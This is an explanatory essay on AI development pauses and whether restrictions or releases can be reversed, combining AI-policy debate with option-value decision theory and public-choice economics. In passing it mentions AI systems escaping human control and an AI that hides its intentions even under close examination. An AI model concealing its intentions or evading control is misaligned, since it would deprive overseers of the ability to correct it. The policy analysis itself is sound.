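# Whether AI pauses and regulations can be reversed when development cannot

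## What counts as reversing a pause, a rule or a release

Proposals to slow or stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on the claim that a government can reverse a pause if the danger turns out to be small, but a company may be unable to reverse the building or release of a system if the danger turns out to be large. Opponents answer that restrictions tend to outlast the reasons for them, that the years lost to a pause cannot be recovered, and that lifting a pause may itself be risky. The argument became public in 2023, when thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop their largest projects for six months.

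### Models, pauses and who controls them

A modern AI system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights against large amounts of data until the model does its tasks well. Compute is the computing power used to train, study or run a model. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A hosted model runs only on the computers of its developer or licensees, who can still switch it off, and users reach it over a network.

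Restraint here means any pause, ban or rule that slows or limits the development or release of AI. A pause is a temporary stop to a stated kind of AI work, and it is called a moratorium when an authority or a whole field declares it. Some pauses have an exit condition, which is an event, date or finding that ends the pause under its own terms.

How easily a pause can be reversed depends largely on who imposes it. A company that stops on its own can start again whenever its managers choose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a leading developer that spends its head start on extra precautions. That pause ends by itself once a competitor catches up. A statutory moratorium binds every company in a country, and ending it early takes a new decision by the legislature or by whichever body the law empowers. Under a treaty, several governments promise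 each other to hold back, and one of them cannot release the rest. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium carries a higher risk of lasting too long than a company's pause does. He sees a further risk in a tightly enforced global prohibition, because development could not continue anywhere.

Pauses that are easier to lift may also provide less time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith points out that a company slowing down alone has only as much time as its lead gives it, which may be very little when everyone is racing. Collective restraint can provide more time because it holds competitors back too, but this also makes it harder for any one party to end.

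### The asymmetry argument and the reply

In its strongest form, the argument for restraint starts from the premise that nobody knows how dangerous the next generations of AI will be, so any decision made now may be a mistake. If a pause proves unnecessary, people lift it once they learn the systems were safe, and they still get most of the benefits, only later. If developers press on and a system escapes human control, in the worst case nobody is left to correct the mistake. Someone who thinks that loss of control is fairly unlikely can still prefer to risk an unnecessary pause, because people can reconsider a pause later.

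Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, defends a careful version of this. He argues that safety research takes time, and that humanity loses if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. He thinks the case is especially strong for having the option to restrain AI, which he calls building the brakes, in case better evidence of danger arrives. This claim is more modest than saying governments should pause now, and it is easier to defend.

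The argument also applies to harms well short of extinction. If an open-weight model turns out to have a dangerous skill, its developer can take down the download page, but people who have already downloaded the model will still have their copies.

The reply is that irreversibility cuts both ways. Bostrom puts the number of people who die each day of disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might in his view cure most of what kills them. If it would, then people who die during a pause have lost something that no later decision restores. He makes the point with a simple comparison between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Let the average person have 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it, and let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

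(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This startling result depends on the word "never", so it counts against a permanent ban but has little bearing on a two-year pause. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary and allows safety work to reduce the risk in the meantime, the best choice in many of his models is a short wait, often of months or a few years, once the capability exists. So even on his assumptions, which count only the interests of people now alive, it matters a great deal whether a temporary pause stays temporary.

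Carlsmith makes a similar calculation that is more favourable to delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, a rate of 0.75 percent, and he assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could quite easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His result, like those of Bostrom's models, depends mostly on a guess about how fast safety research reduces risk.

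### Four questions

People on the two sides often mean different things by "reversible". Four questions, put to restraint and to development alike, keep the meanings apart:

1. Who can undo the choice?
2. How fast can they do it?
3. What does it cost them and others?
4. Does the earlier situation return?

The word "reversible" tends to hide the difference between undoing a decision and undoing its effects. A country might ban the training of large AI models and repeal the ban after ten years. The legislature can restore the earlier law with one vote, but it can't undo the effects of the delay. At Bostrom's daily figure, about 620 million people die worldwide in a decade. Nobody knows how many of them AI developed without the ban would have saved, but repeal can't save any of them. Researchers will also have moved to other work, and rival countries may have gone ahead.

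A company might publish a model's weights on Monday and withdraw them on Friday, after a thousand people have downloaded the file. Each of those people can still run, alter or pass on the model. Yet the release looks more reversible than the ban on the first three questions, because the company needed nobody's permission to withdraw the weights, acted within the week and spent almost nothing.

Neither reversal restores the starting point. Once research resumes, the country's loss stops growing or begins to shrink, whereas the copies of the company's model keep working and can increase in number. Which is worse depends on what the model can do and what the banned research would have produced, so calling either one irreversible is not enough to decide.

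### Could a temporary pause become indefinite?

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises a written debate on pausing AI that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted that year. The participants all took the danger from AI seriously but disagreed about what a pause was, whether one could work and whether it would help. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that people who asked for a short pause might get a very long one.

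Barnett defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that hold back the spread of advanced AI until more than ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. The restrictions have no fixed, predictable end, but they need not last forever. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost below $25 per hour of thinking. He put the chance of such restrictions at between 10 and 50 percent, a personal judgment he supported with analogies and reasoning about incentives rather than a model or a count of past cases.

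He saw three routes to this outcome. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law because they feared the technology itself, much as many people fear human cloning. They could declare a short pause and then keep extending it, as Germany did with its three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. Or they could leave AI development legal but regulate it so strictly that it nearly stopped, as he said had happened to nuclear power in the United States.

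The second route matters most for the asymmetry argument, because the people who start the pause really do intend to end it. Barnett thought extending the pause would be the default. If companies had to prove a system safe, he doubted that any could do so within six months and was unsure whether they could within decades, since the central worry is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. Other groups might also come to support the pause for different reasons, such as protecting jobs. And if chips kept improving while training was paused, lifting the pause could bring a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Governments that foresaw the jump might extend the pause a little longer, which would make the jump larger.

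He also thought that a pause could change the society that maintains it. Cheaper computing would make the ban harder to enforce each year, and governments might need worldwide surveillance to keep it in place for more than a few decades. The distrust and habits of control that developed under such a regime could outlast it. One answer to the fourth question is therefore that even if the pause were successfully lifted, people might be less free than they were before it began.

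This last argument fits poorly with the rest of his case. If enforcement becomes so hard that only a global police state could manage it, most long pauses will fail and therefore end. Alexander took that view, arguing that treaties usually go wrong because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and that voters who would accept an AI ban would stop supporting it once it reached their laptops. Using a forecasting tool that then predicted transformative AI in 2040, he found that even drastic cuts in everyone's compute delayed it to 2070 at the latest. But he was not wholly reassured, and he remarked that people a century ago would have thought California would need a police state to all but ban new housing.

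Part of this disagreement is about words. A delay from 2040 to 2070 is temporary in Alexander's sense, but three times as long as the ten years Barnett required. David Manheim, who had opposed Barnett in the debate and argued for a regulator with power over the most advanced models, ended up between the two. According to *Pause For Thought*, he was mostly convinced of Barnett's claim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not accept that a policy would stay in force indefinitely once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant.

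### Two ways for a pause to backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Two of them concern whether and how the pause ends. In the first, governments present the pause as a brief moratorium for safety work, but it becomes a permanent ban in practice, or they keep extending it without ever calling it permanent. In the second, the pause ends, but chips and algorithms have improved in the meantime. Developers can then advance very rapidly, which carries more risk than steady progress would have, and the world has had no chance to get used to the systems in between. The unused compute that builds up this way is called a hardware overhang.

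Bostrom suggests that a pause could be extended indefinitely without anyone acting in bad faith. A swimmer who has resolved to go in reaches the cold water and decides to wait a minute, then decides the same thing a minute later. A body with the power to launch superintelligence could postpone each launch date in the same way. Waiting a few more decades could also make sense for the people in charge, given their age and health, and then for their successors when those decades have passed. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this where several actors can go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

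The list gives no probabilities for these possibilities, and some of them conflict. A permanent ban never releases its overhang. A pause that also covered chips and algorithms would leave a smaller overhang, but it would require a far wider ban, with more to enforce and later dismantle.

### When persistence is the aim

Some advocates of restraint would not consider a long pause a failure. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, has since published a statement with more than 71,000 signatures that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories want it "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. These conditions have no deadline, so if scientists still disagree after thirty years, a prohibition still in force would be what the signatories asked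 for.

Evidence that a restriction is stuck would therefore be that it remains in force after its exit condition has been met, or that nothing could meet that condition. The restriction's length does not show this. Barnett's doubts about proving safety concern the second problem. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, shares some of them. He warns against demanding formal proof or an extremely thorough consensus, because other dangers accumulate during the wait. He prefers standards for each new level of capability that developers can realistically meet and that regulators adjust as the downsides of delay change.

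Because the statement also demands public support, safety research alone could not end the prohibition. Even if scientists agreed that a system was safe, voters might still oppose it because they feared for their jobs or distrusted the companies. For people who think the public should have a veto over superintelligence, that is a reason to include the condition. The statement does not appoint anyone to judge when either condition has been met.

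## What decision theory says when both choices may be irreversible

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked how much it is worth to delay an irreversible decision about wild land or forests if people may learn something in the meantime. Their answer supports the asymmetry argument as long as people can easily end the delay. Later economists dropped that condition, and without it the theory doesn't favour either side.

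### The value of putting off a decision

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that a planner could develop now or later. Development would be permanent, and nobody knew how much people would value the wild land in the future. A planner who compares only average benefits with average costs treats the choice as if it had to be made today. A planner who waits may learn what the land is worth and can still develop it afterwards. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk should count it.

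Henry (1974) reached the same conclusion in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. His example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, a result now known as the irreversibility effect.

An invented technology shows how this works. It has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case it yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. Otherwise it is dangerous and causes a single loss of 100. Developing it now is worth

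0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

The alternative is to pause for one period, find out the truth, and develop the technology only if it is safe. The pause gives up the first period's benefits but avoids the loss, so it is worth

0.9 × 10 = 9.

Pausing has a higher value than developing now, by 1. But developing now also has a positive value, so someone who asked only whether its expected benefits exceed its expected harm would have gone ahead.

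The pause is the better choice only because people learn something during it. If they learn nothing, developing the technology in the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, because only one period of benefits remains to set against the same danger. The best choice is then to leave the technology alone, so the pause is worth 0. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 9 − 0 = 9. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

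Most research provides something between full knowledge and none. If the pause has a probability *q* of settling the question, it is worth 9*q*, and it beats developing now only when *q* is above eight ninths, or about 89 percent. Barnett doubts that companies could prove an AI system safe within decades. If he is right, *q* is low for a short pause, which then loses most of its option value even when governments lift it on time.

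*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another, because later gains don't easily make up for having less while they wait.

### When the regulation is the investment

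Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. If a company cannot recover the money it spends on a factory and will soon know more about demand, building today means giving up the option to wait and then decide against the factory. The usual advice, to build if the expected returns exceed the cost, leaves out the value of that option. Dixit and Pindyck's rule is therefore to invest only when the expected returns exceed the cost by at least that value.

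*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the Dixit-Pindyck value relates to the quasi-option value that Fisher had defined with Arrow. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) treats the two as separate measures. For the invented technology, the quasi-option value is 9, but the Dixit-Pindyck value is only 1, because it compares waiting with the best choice available today, which is worth 8. An advocate who gave 9 as the gain from pausing would be counting 8 units that people could have had without a pause.

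In both of these theories, the irreversible step is building something. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998, later version published in 2000) also applies the reasoning to regulation. A pollution rule may force power companies to install scrubbers or manufacturers to scrap their machines, and they cannot recover these costs if the pollution turns out to be harmless. That is a reason to wait before regulating. But a pollutant may stay in the air for decades, and the damage to an ecosystem may be permanent. Early action prevents harm that later action cannot repair, which is a reason to regulate before the evidence is complete. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both considerations, so it can favor regulating too early or too late.

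Pindyck's numerical example has a factory sector that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Ending the emissions for good costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. Each ton already in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and this figure drifts up and down at random as technology and tastes change. About 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. Without uncertainty, the government should act once the harm reaches $16. With uncertainty, that trigger rises by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no general tendency to rise or fall, then

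γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*d*/σ²),

where *d* is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates from year to year. With a discount rate of 4 percent and fluctuations of 20 percent, γ is 2 and the trigger doubles to $32. At the present harm of $20, a government that follows the ordinary test would act at once, and one that counts the option would wait. If the fluctuations are 40 percent, the trigger is almost $60.

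In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means later regulation. He explains that adopting a regulation commits society to sunk costs far into the future, whereas a short delay adds only a little pollution. He concedes that treating every cost of a policy as unrecoverable may be extreme.

Either acting now or waiting can be the better choice in the simpler model in Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001). A government can act now or wait ten years, by which time it will know whether the harm is $10 or $30 per ton. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the other figures stay the same. By the ordinary test, acting now brings a net gain of $500 million, but waiting, and then acting only if the harm is $30, is worth $87 million more. If the pollutant disappears at 1 percent a year instead of 2, its damage lasts longer, and acting now becomes better than waiting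 by $162 million. In an earlier model by Charles Kolstad, which Pindyck describes in his 1998 paper, faster learning was a reason to pollute less at the start if regulation had no sunk cost. If regulation did have sunk costs, the effect of uncertainty could go in either direction.

Pindyck then allows the government to repeal the policy after ten years and recover part of its cost. If it can recover 90 percent, acting now is worth $98 million more than waiting, even though the pollutant disappears at the faster rate. The break-even point is about 75 percent. If the government can recover less than 62.5 percent, it would keep the policy even after learning that the harm is only $10, because the money saved by repeal would not cover the damage from renewed emissions. This is the closest his work comes to the asymmetry argument, since it supports adopting a restriction early when undoing it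 costs little, and that support weakens as the cost rises.

An AI pause would do fairly well by this test in economic terms, since most of its cost would stop growing once it ended. But Pindyck also notes in his conclusions that policies have large sunk costs "of a political nature", because they are hard to adopt and hard to change once in place. He does not estimate these costs. For AI, they may matter more than the sunk costs of equipment such as scrubbers.

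When he widens the range of possible harm in his model from $10–$30 to $0–$40, keeping the average at $20, the gain from waiting to regulate rises from $87 million to $506 million. The worse worst case adds nothing to this gain. The increase comes entirely from the good outcome, in which the pollution proves harmless and a government that acted early regrets it. A company about to release a dangerous system would regret acting early in the bad outcome instead. Both sides in the AI debate can therefore appeal to option value, and they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about which step is harder to reverse.

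### If the pause sticks, or a recall works

The example of the invented technology can include both kinds of irreversibility. Let *r* be the probability that nobody lifts the pause even after the technology has proved safe. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − *r*), which is less than the 8 from developing now if *r* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Public-choice theory, the economic study of how voters, officials and interest groups behave, gives reasons why *r* might be higher than that.

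Now let *s* be the probability that developers can recall a dangerous system before it does its damage. Developing now is then worth 8 + 10*s*. If the pause is sure to end on time, a recall chance above 10 percent is enough to make developing now the better choice. With both probabilities in play, the pause is better only if

9*r* + 10*s* < 1.

If both are 5 percent, the pause is narrowly the better choice, and if both are 6 percent, it is the worse one, so a disagreement too small for any study to settle would reverse the decision.

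A larger loss makes the pause much harder to beat. The table assumes no recall.

| Loss if the technology is dangerous | Value of developing now | Chance of sticking above which the pause loses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 11% |
| 120 | 6 | 33% |
| 150 | 3 | 67% |
| 200 | −2 | none |

With a loss of 200, pausing is the better choice whatever the value of *r*, because even a permanent ban is worth 0 and developing now is worth less than that. The value of *r* matters only when the loss is below 180, the point where the expected harm equals the expected benefit. This explains why people who expect AI to cause human extinction are often unmoved by the warning that a pause might last forever. If they are right about the size and likelihood of the loss, even a permanent pause is better than developing now. But a recall chance above 55 percent would make developing now the better choice even at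 a loss of 200.

A longer future increases the benefits lost if a pause becomes permanent. If the safe technology yields 10 units in each of ten periods, and the loss stays at 100, developing now is worth 80 and a one-period pause is worth 81. Pausing is then the worse choice if the chance of the pause becoming permanent is above about 1.2 percent, because a permanent pause forfeits the remaining nine periods of benefits. Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence and never launching it has the same structure. But a longer future also gives humanity more to lose in a catastrophe, so extending the benefits while keeping the loss at 100 biases the calculation towards development.

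The arithmetic assumes that the chance of a pause sticking is unrelated to the chance of learning, but the two are probably linked. If a law ends a pause only when scientists establish that the technology is safe, then the less likely they are to do so, the more likely the pause is to last indefinitely. A fixed end date would break this link, but the pause could then end while the danger was still unknown. The example also ignores any danger the pause itself creates, such as a hardware overhang.

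### Losses that nothing can replace

The examples so far put every loss on the same scale as the benefits. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) questions what people mean when they call a loss irreversible. He observes that time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. A wasted afternoon cannot be recovered, but governments don't need a policy for it. The term needs a clearer meaning because it appears in some versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before the science is settled.

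One of his two conceptions is option value, the worth of keeping choices open until people know more. The other concerns harms, such as the extinction of a species, that differ in kind from ordinary costs because nothing else can make up for them. A lost harvest is an ordinary cost, since a government can compensate the farmers for it.

Under the first conception, the arithmetic above is the right method, and the disagreement is about the numbers. Under the second, recording a loss as 100 or 200 leaves out part of what is at stake. Advocates of restraint can fairly say this about human extinction, and Bostrom could say it about the people who die during a pause. Extinction is a far larger loss, and it also ends all further choices. But a principle that forbids every irreplaceable loss would forbid both developing and pausing, so people who invoke it still have to say which losses they would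 accept.

### Speed limits for AI

There are options between stopping and going ahead at full speed. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) describes a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, and finds that gradual adoption is best. A slow start limits the damage if the technology turns out badly, while still providing some of the benefits.

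However, waiting does not always reveal what a technology can do, because some faults show up only when developers build a more powerful version or when many people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing in one model. Learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits, while learning by doing is risky because developers cannot undo an increase in the technology's scale.

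In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period, and a regulator decides what to tax or forbid. The technology is either good or bad for society, and neither of them knows which at the start. The company learns at least as much as the regulator. It also has a stronger incentive to scale up than society does, because it ignores part of the harm to others or captures an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator does not know how strong that incentive is or what the company has learned.

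Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and it charges the company nothing below that cap. The regulator can raise the cap if good news arrives, whether from use or simply from the passage of time, and can leave it where it is if the news is bad.

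They prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, where the worst case covers whatever the company might know and however keen it might be to scale. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than follow its own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more than that path delivers. The harder step is to show that the speed limit never delivers less. A company that scales right up to the cap follows the regulator's path. A company that goes more slowly has a reason for caution, perhaps because it has seen a warning sign or wants to keep the chance of stopping later. Since the company is keener to scale than society is, any reason strong enough to slow it down also justifies the slower pace for society.

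The second result concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot find a replacement that does at least as well against every possible company and better against some. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. A policy that also rewarded the company for scaling right up to the cap might offer the same guarantee at first, but the regulator would later want to withdraw the reward because it would discourage a company that had seen signs of danger from stopping early.

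Because the policy is time-consistent, the regulator will still want to raise the cap when the plan calls for it. No law has to bind it to an earlier promise, and it is not tempted to hold the cap down after good news or to abandon it before the evidence is in. This is reassuring for anyone who worries about how restraint ends. The result depends on a regulator that pursues society's interests and can raise the cap freely. It does not cover a regulator that fears blame for an accident more than it values the benefits people miss, or one that needs a new vote in a divided legislature to raise the cap.

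Their main model concentrates on learning and leaves out safety research. In an extension, a bad technology can become good over time, but more slowly the further the company has already scaled it up. The speed limit remains the best policy, with a different cap. For the invented technology, suppose a one-period pause teaches nobody whether it is safe, but research lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to *p*. Developing it afterwards is worth 10 − 110*p*, which beats developing at once only if *p* is below about 1.8 percent. A pause without learning is therefore worthwhile only if the safety work removes more than four fifths of the danger.

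In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They are not campaigning for a pause, and they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They make the same assumptions about reversal as the asymmetry argument. The scale of the technology can never fall, which corresponds to setting *s* at zero. The cap can never fall either, but the regulator can raise it freely, which corresponds to setting *r* at zero. Critics of a pause dispute the assumption that *r* is zero. That assumption matters more for a speed limit than for a single pause, because a regulator has to loosen a speed limit many times. If each increase in the cap had a 5 percent chance of getting stuck for good, the chance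 of a permanent halt within the first ten increases would be about 40 percent.

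## Why public-choice theory expects restrictions to outlive their reasons

How hard a restriction is to remove depends on who would lose if it ended and what they could do to keep it. Public-choice economists assume that people pursue their own interests in politics much as they do in business. On that assumption, a rule can outlast the reasons for it even if nobody involved is corrupt or foolish.

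### Who has a reason to lobby

The economist Mancur Olson described the basic mechanism in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule brings ten companies $8 million each per year and costs 100 million consumers $1 each per year, a net loss of $20 million. Each company will pay lobbyists to keep the rule, but an afternoon spent opposing it is worth more to a consumer than the dollar at stake. Even consumers who care can leave the work to others, since they would benefit from repeal whether or not they helped. Econlib (2012) gives the example of a proposed American popcorn subsidy, which growers had a strong reason to lobby for and almost nobody else had a reason to learn about.

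George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), used this logic to argue that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He thought they most want control over who may enter the business, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, the economist Gordon Tullock recalled that when Alaska considered handing out its oil revenue in cash, officials realised they had a similar problem, because any American could move there to collect it.

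Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes, had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. The number of licensed motor carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1959, although trucking companies were carrying far more freight. When he wrote, companies were still filing more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year. Industries also sought limits on substitutes for their own products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

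Stigler argued that politicians go along with this because a representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, while the many voters who would have paid slightly more because of each favour barely notice the refusal. His statistical evidence was weaker than his examples. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, but across eleven occupations more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

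### How a rule creates its own defenders

Lobbying explains how an industry gets a rule, but it doesn't fully explain why the rule lasts. Farmers strong enough to defend a subsidy are presumably strong enough to win one, so they would have it today even if no earlier government had introduced it. Coate and Morris (1995) pointed out this gap in *Policy Persistence* and suggested that a policy becomes worth more to people after it is introduced, because they spend money to take advantage of it and cannot get that money back.

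Their model has one company, two markets and two periods. Invented figures that meet its conditions show how it works. The company earns 10 in an ordinary market. In the other, it earns 15 if a government policy favours that market and 5 if not. Moving between the markets costs 3. The policy costs citizens 12 whenever the company uses it. The politician in charge values a unit of contributions from the company as highly as a unit of national wealth.

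Before the company has moved, the policy would raise its profit from 10 to 15 − 3 = 12, so it would pay at most 2 to get it. National wealth would fall from 10 to 15 − 3 − 12 = 0, so the politician would want 10 to adopt the policy. The company won't pay that much, so the policy isn't adopted.

Now suppose an earlier government had introduced the policy and the company had moved. The company would earn 15 if the policy stayed, but only 7 after paying to move back if it ended, so it would pay up to 8 to keep the policy. National wealth would be 7 without the policy and 15 − 12 = 3 with it, so the politician would accept as little as 4 to keep it.

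| | Most the company would pay | Least the politician would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company has not moved | 2 | 10 | No policy |
| Company has moved | 8 | 4 | Policy stays |

The policy survives only because it was there before. If moving cost nothing, the company would pay the same for the policy whether or not it was already in place. Coate and Morris therefore expect a policy to last longer when people have sunk more money into adapting to it.

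The result depends on the strong assumptions that citizens cannot organise and cannot replace the politician with a more public-spirited one. If there are several companies, each may wait for the others to pay the lobbyists, and the policy may then lapse. But if the assumptions hold, a government may also refuse a temporary policy that would benefit everyone, because it correctly expects that a later government will keep it. In the same way, fear that an AI pause would not be lifted could prevent a short pause that both sides would have accepted.

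Tullock showed in 1975 that people may defend a rule even when they no longer profit from it. His main example was the taxi medallion, a permit that some cities require for each cab. The Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* explains that when a city limits the number of medallions while demand grows, each one becomes more profitable, and buyers bid up the price until it reflects the expected profit. If a medallion brings in an extra $10,000 a year and investors want a 5 percent return, it sells for about $200,000. The first owner keeps that gain, and *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe 2019) describes how the next owner earns only a normal return. But the next owner would lose the whole $200,000 if the city abolished the limit.

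The Manhattan Institute calculated that the price of a New York taxi medallion rose by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, and one sold for $1.26 million. Many drivers who would have been hurt by repeal had never received a windfall from the limit. Tullock called this the transitional gains trap because the policy's gains are temporary, while ending it would cause a lasting loss. Offsetting Behaviour's *Liquor traps* (2013) notes that a government could tax the people who gain from repeal and compensate the owners, but that voters rarely understand or support such transfers. AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* quotes Tullock's advice to avoid creating more such traps.

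### Moral allies, cautious officials and crises

Most restrictions also have supporters who seek no personal gain. The title of Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) refers to laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, which made them respectable, and bootleggers supported the laws because they removed legal competition. Such an alliance can help a rule outlast its original justification, because the people who profit from it still have a reason to support it when the moral case weakens.

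Yandle once believed that regulators chose expensive rules because they knew too little economics. After working with them in Washington, he concluded that they were limiting the burdens on themselves, and the first burden he listed was the consequences of making a mistake.

An official who approves products is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful one than for refusing a good one. Suppose a new drug would save 100 lives but has a 1 percent chance of a hidden defect that would kill 1,000 people. Approving it would save a net 90 lives on average, but if the defect appears, newspapers will name the official who signed the approval. If the official refuses, 100 people will die of a disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a drug could have helped. An official who wants to keep the job will therefore ask for another trial.

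The bias weakens when people know what they are missing. In the late 1980s, American AIDS patients knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and they protested until regulators sped up access. People who might benefit from an AI system that nobody has built are in a much worse position to protest.

Crises add restrictions, and some outlast the crisis. The economic historian Robert Higgs described this ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how the American government grew. In a war or depression the public demands action, and the government takes powers that voters would have resisted in calmer times. It later gives up only some of them, because by then the new agencies have staff and clients, courts have accepted the powers, and people have got used to them. The next crisis therefore starts from a higher level of government power. How many controls remain varies a great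 deal. The United States, for example, ended most of its rationing and price controls within about two years of the end of the Second World War. After an AI disaster, much would depend on whether a legislature acting in a hurry included an exit condition.

### A vote on lifting a restriction

So far, a restriction has lasted because a few people have more influence than their numbers would give them. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that an ordinary majority vote can have the same result. Suppose 100 people vote on whether to lift a restriction. Forty of them know that they would gain 5 each. Of the other 60, 20 would gain 5 and 40 would lose 4, but none of them knows which group they would be in. Each of the 60 therefore expects

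(20 × 5 − 40 × 4) / 60 = −1,

and votes against. The proposal fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained and the total gain would have been 60 × 5 − 40 × 4 = 140. The voters needn't be unusually cautious or badly informed about the overall effect. They could all know that a majority would benefit and still vote this way.

If a government lifted the restriction anyway, everyone would learn whether they had gained or lost, and the 60 winners would outvote the 40 losers if anyone tried to restore it. Fernandez and Rodrik saw this pattern in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened trade despite opposition from business owners, who later became the firmest defenders of open trade.

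In principle, the winners could offer beforehand to compensate the losers. Paying each loser 4 would cost 160 out of total gains of 300. But once the restriction was gone, the 60 winners could vote to stop the payments, and voters who foresaw this would have no reason to trust the offer.

The same figures could apply to a vote to impose a pause, with unrestricted AI development as the status quo. The bias would then work against the pause, even if most people would have been glad of it afterwards. Fernandez and Rodrik found that trying a change is safer than rejecting it in one respect, because voters who adopt a change and dislike it have learned who loses from it and can repeal it, while voters who reject it learn nothing new. This supports the claim that people can correct a mistaken pause. It applies best to a short pause, because voters would still remember what they had gained from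 AI progress before it, whereas after twenty years lifting the pause would be the uncertain change.

The voting result depends on 40 of the 100 voters knowing in advance that they will gain, which leaves the other 60 with worse odds. If all 100 were equally unsure how they would fare, each would expect to gain 1.4 and the proposal would pass unanimously. *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone's 2004 reply to the original article, further objects that some people adapt to a change at a cost and, once they have paid it, want the change to stay. One of the 40 losers might be down by 4 because retraining cost 9 and the new job pays 5 more. That person would have voted against lifting the restriction, but would now lose 5 if it returned. Ciccone concluded that uncertainty need not create a bias against reform, because it can also lead voters to adopt and keep reforms they would have rejected if they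 had known their own costs.

### What happened to the airlines

The restrictions Stigler used as his best examples soon ended, even though airlines and trucking companies were organised, well connected and protected from competition, while their customers were scattered. Congress began to deregulate air routes and fares in 1978, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the start of 1985. Another law opened much of the trucking business to competition in 1980.

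Yandle offered several explanations. Higher fuel prices made roundabout routes and empty return trips expensive for trucking companies. People had moved to other parts of the country, which made the old route structures less useful. Airlines had new types of aircraft, and economists had published extensive research on the costs of regulation. In telephones, microwave and satellite technology opened up profitable fields that AT&T could not enter because of its protected status. A regulated company can therefore come to advocate repeal when circumstances change.

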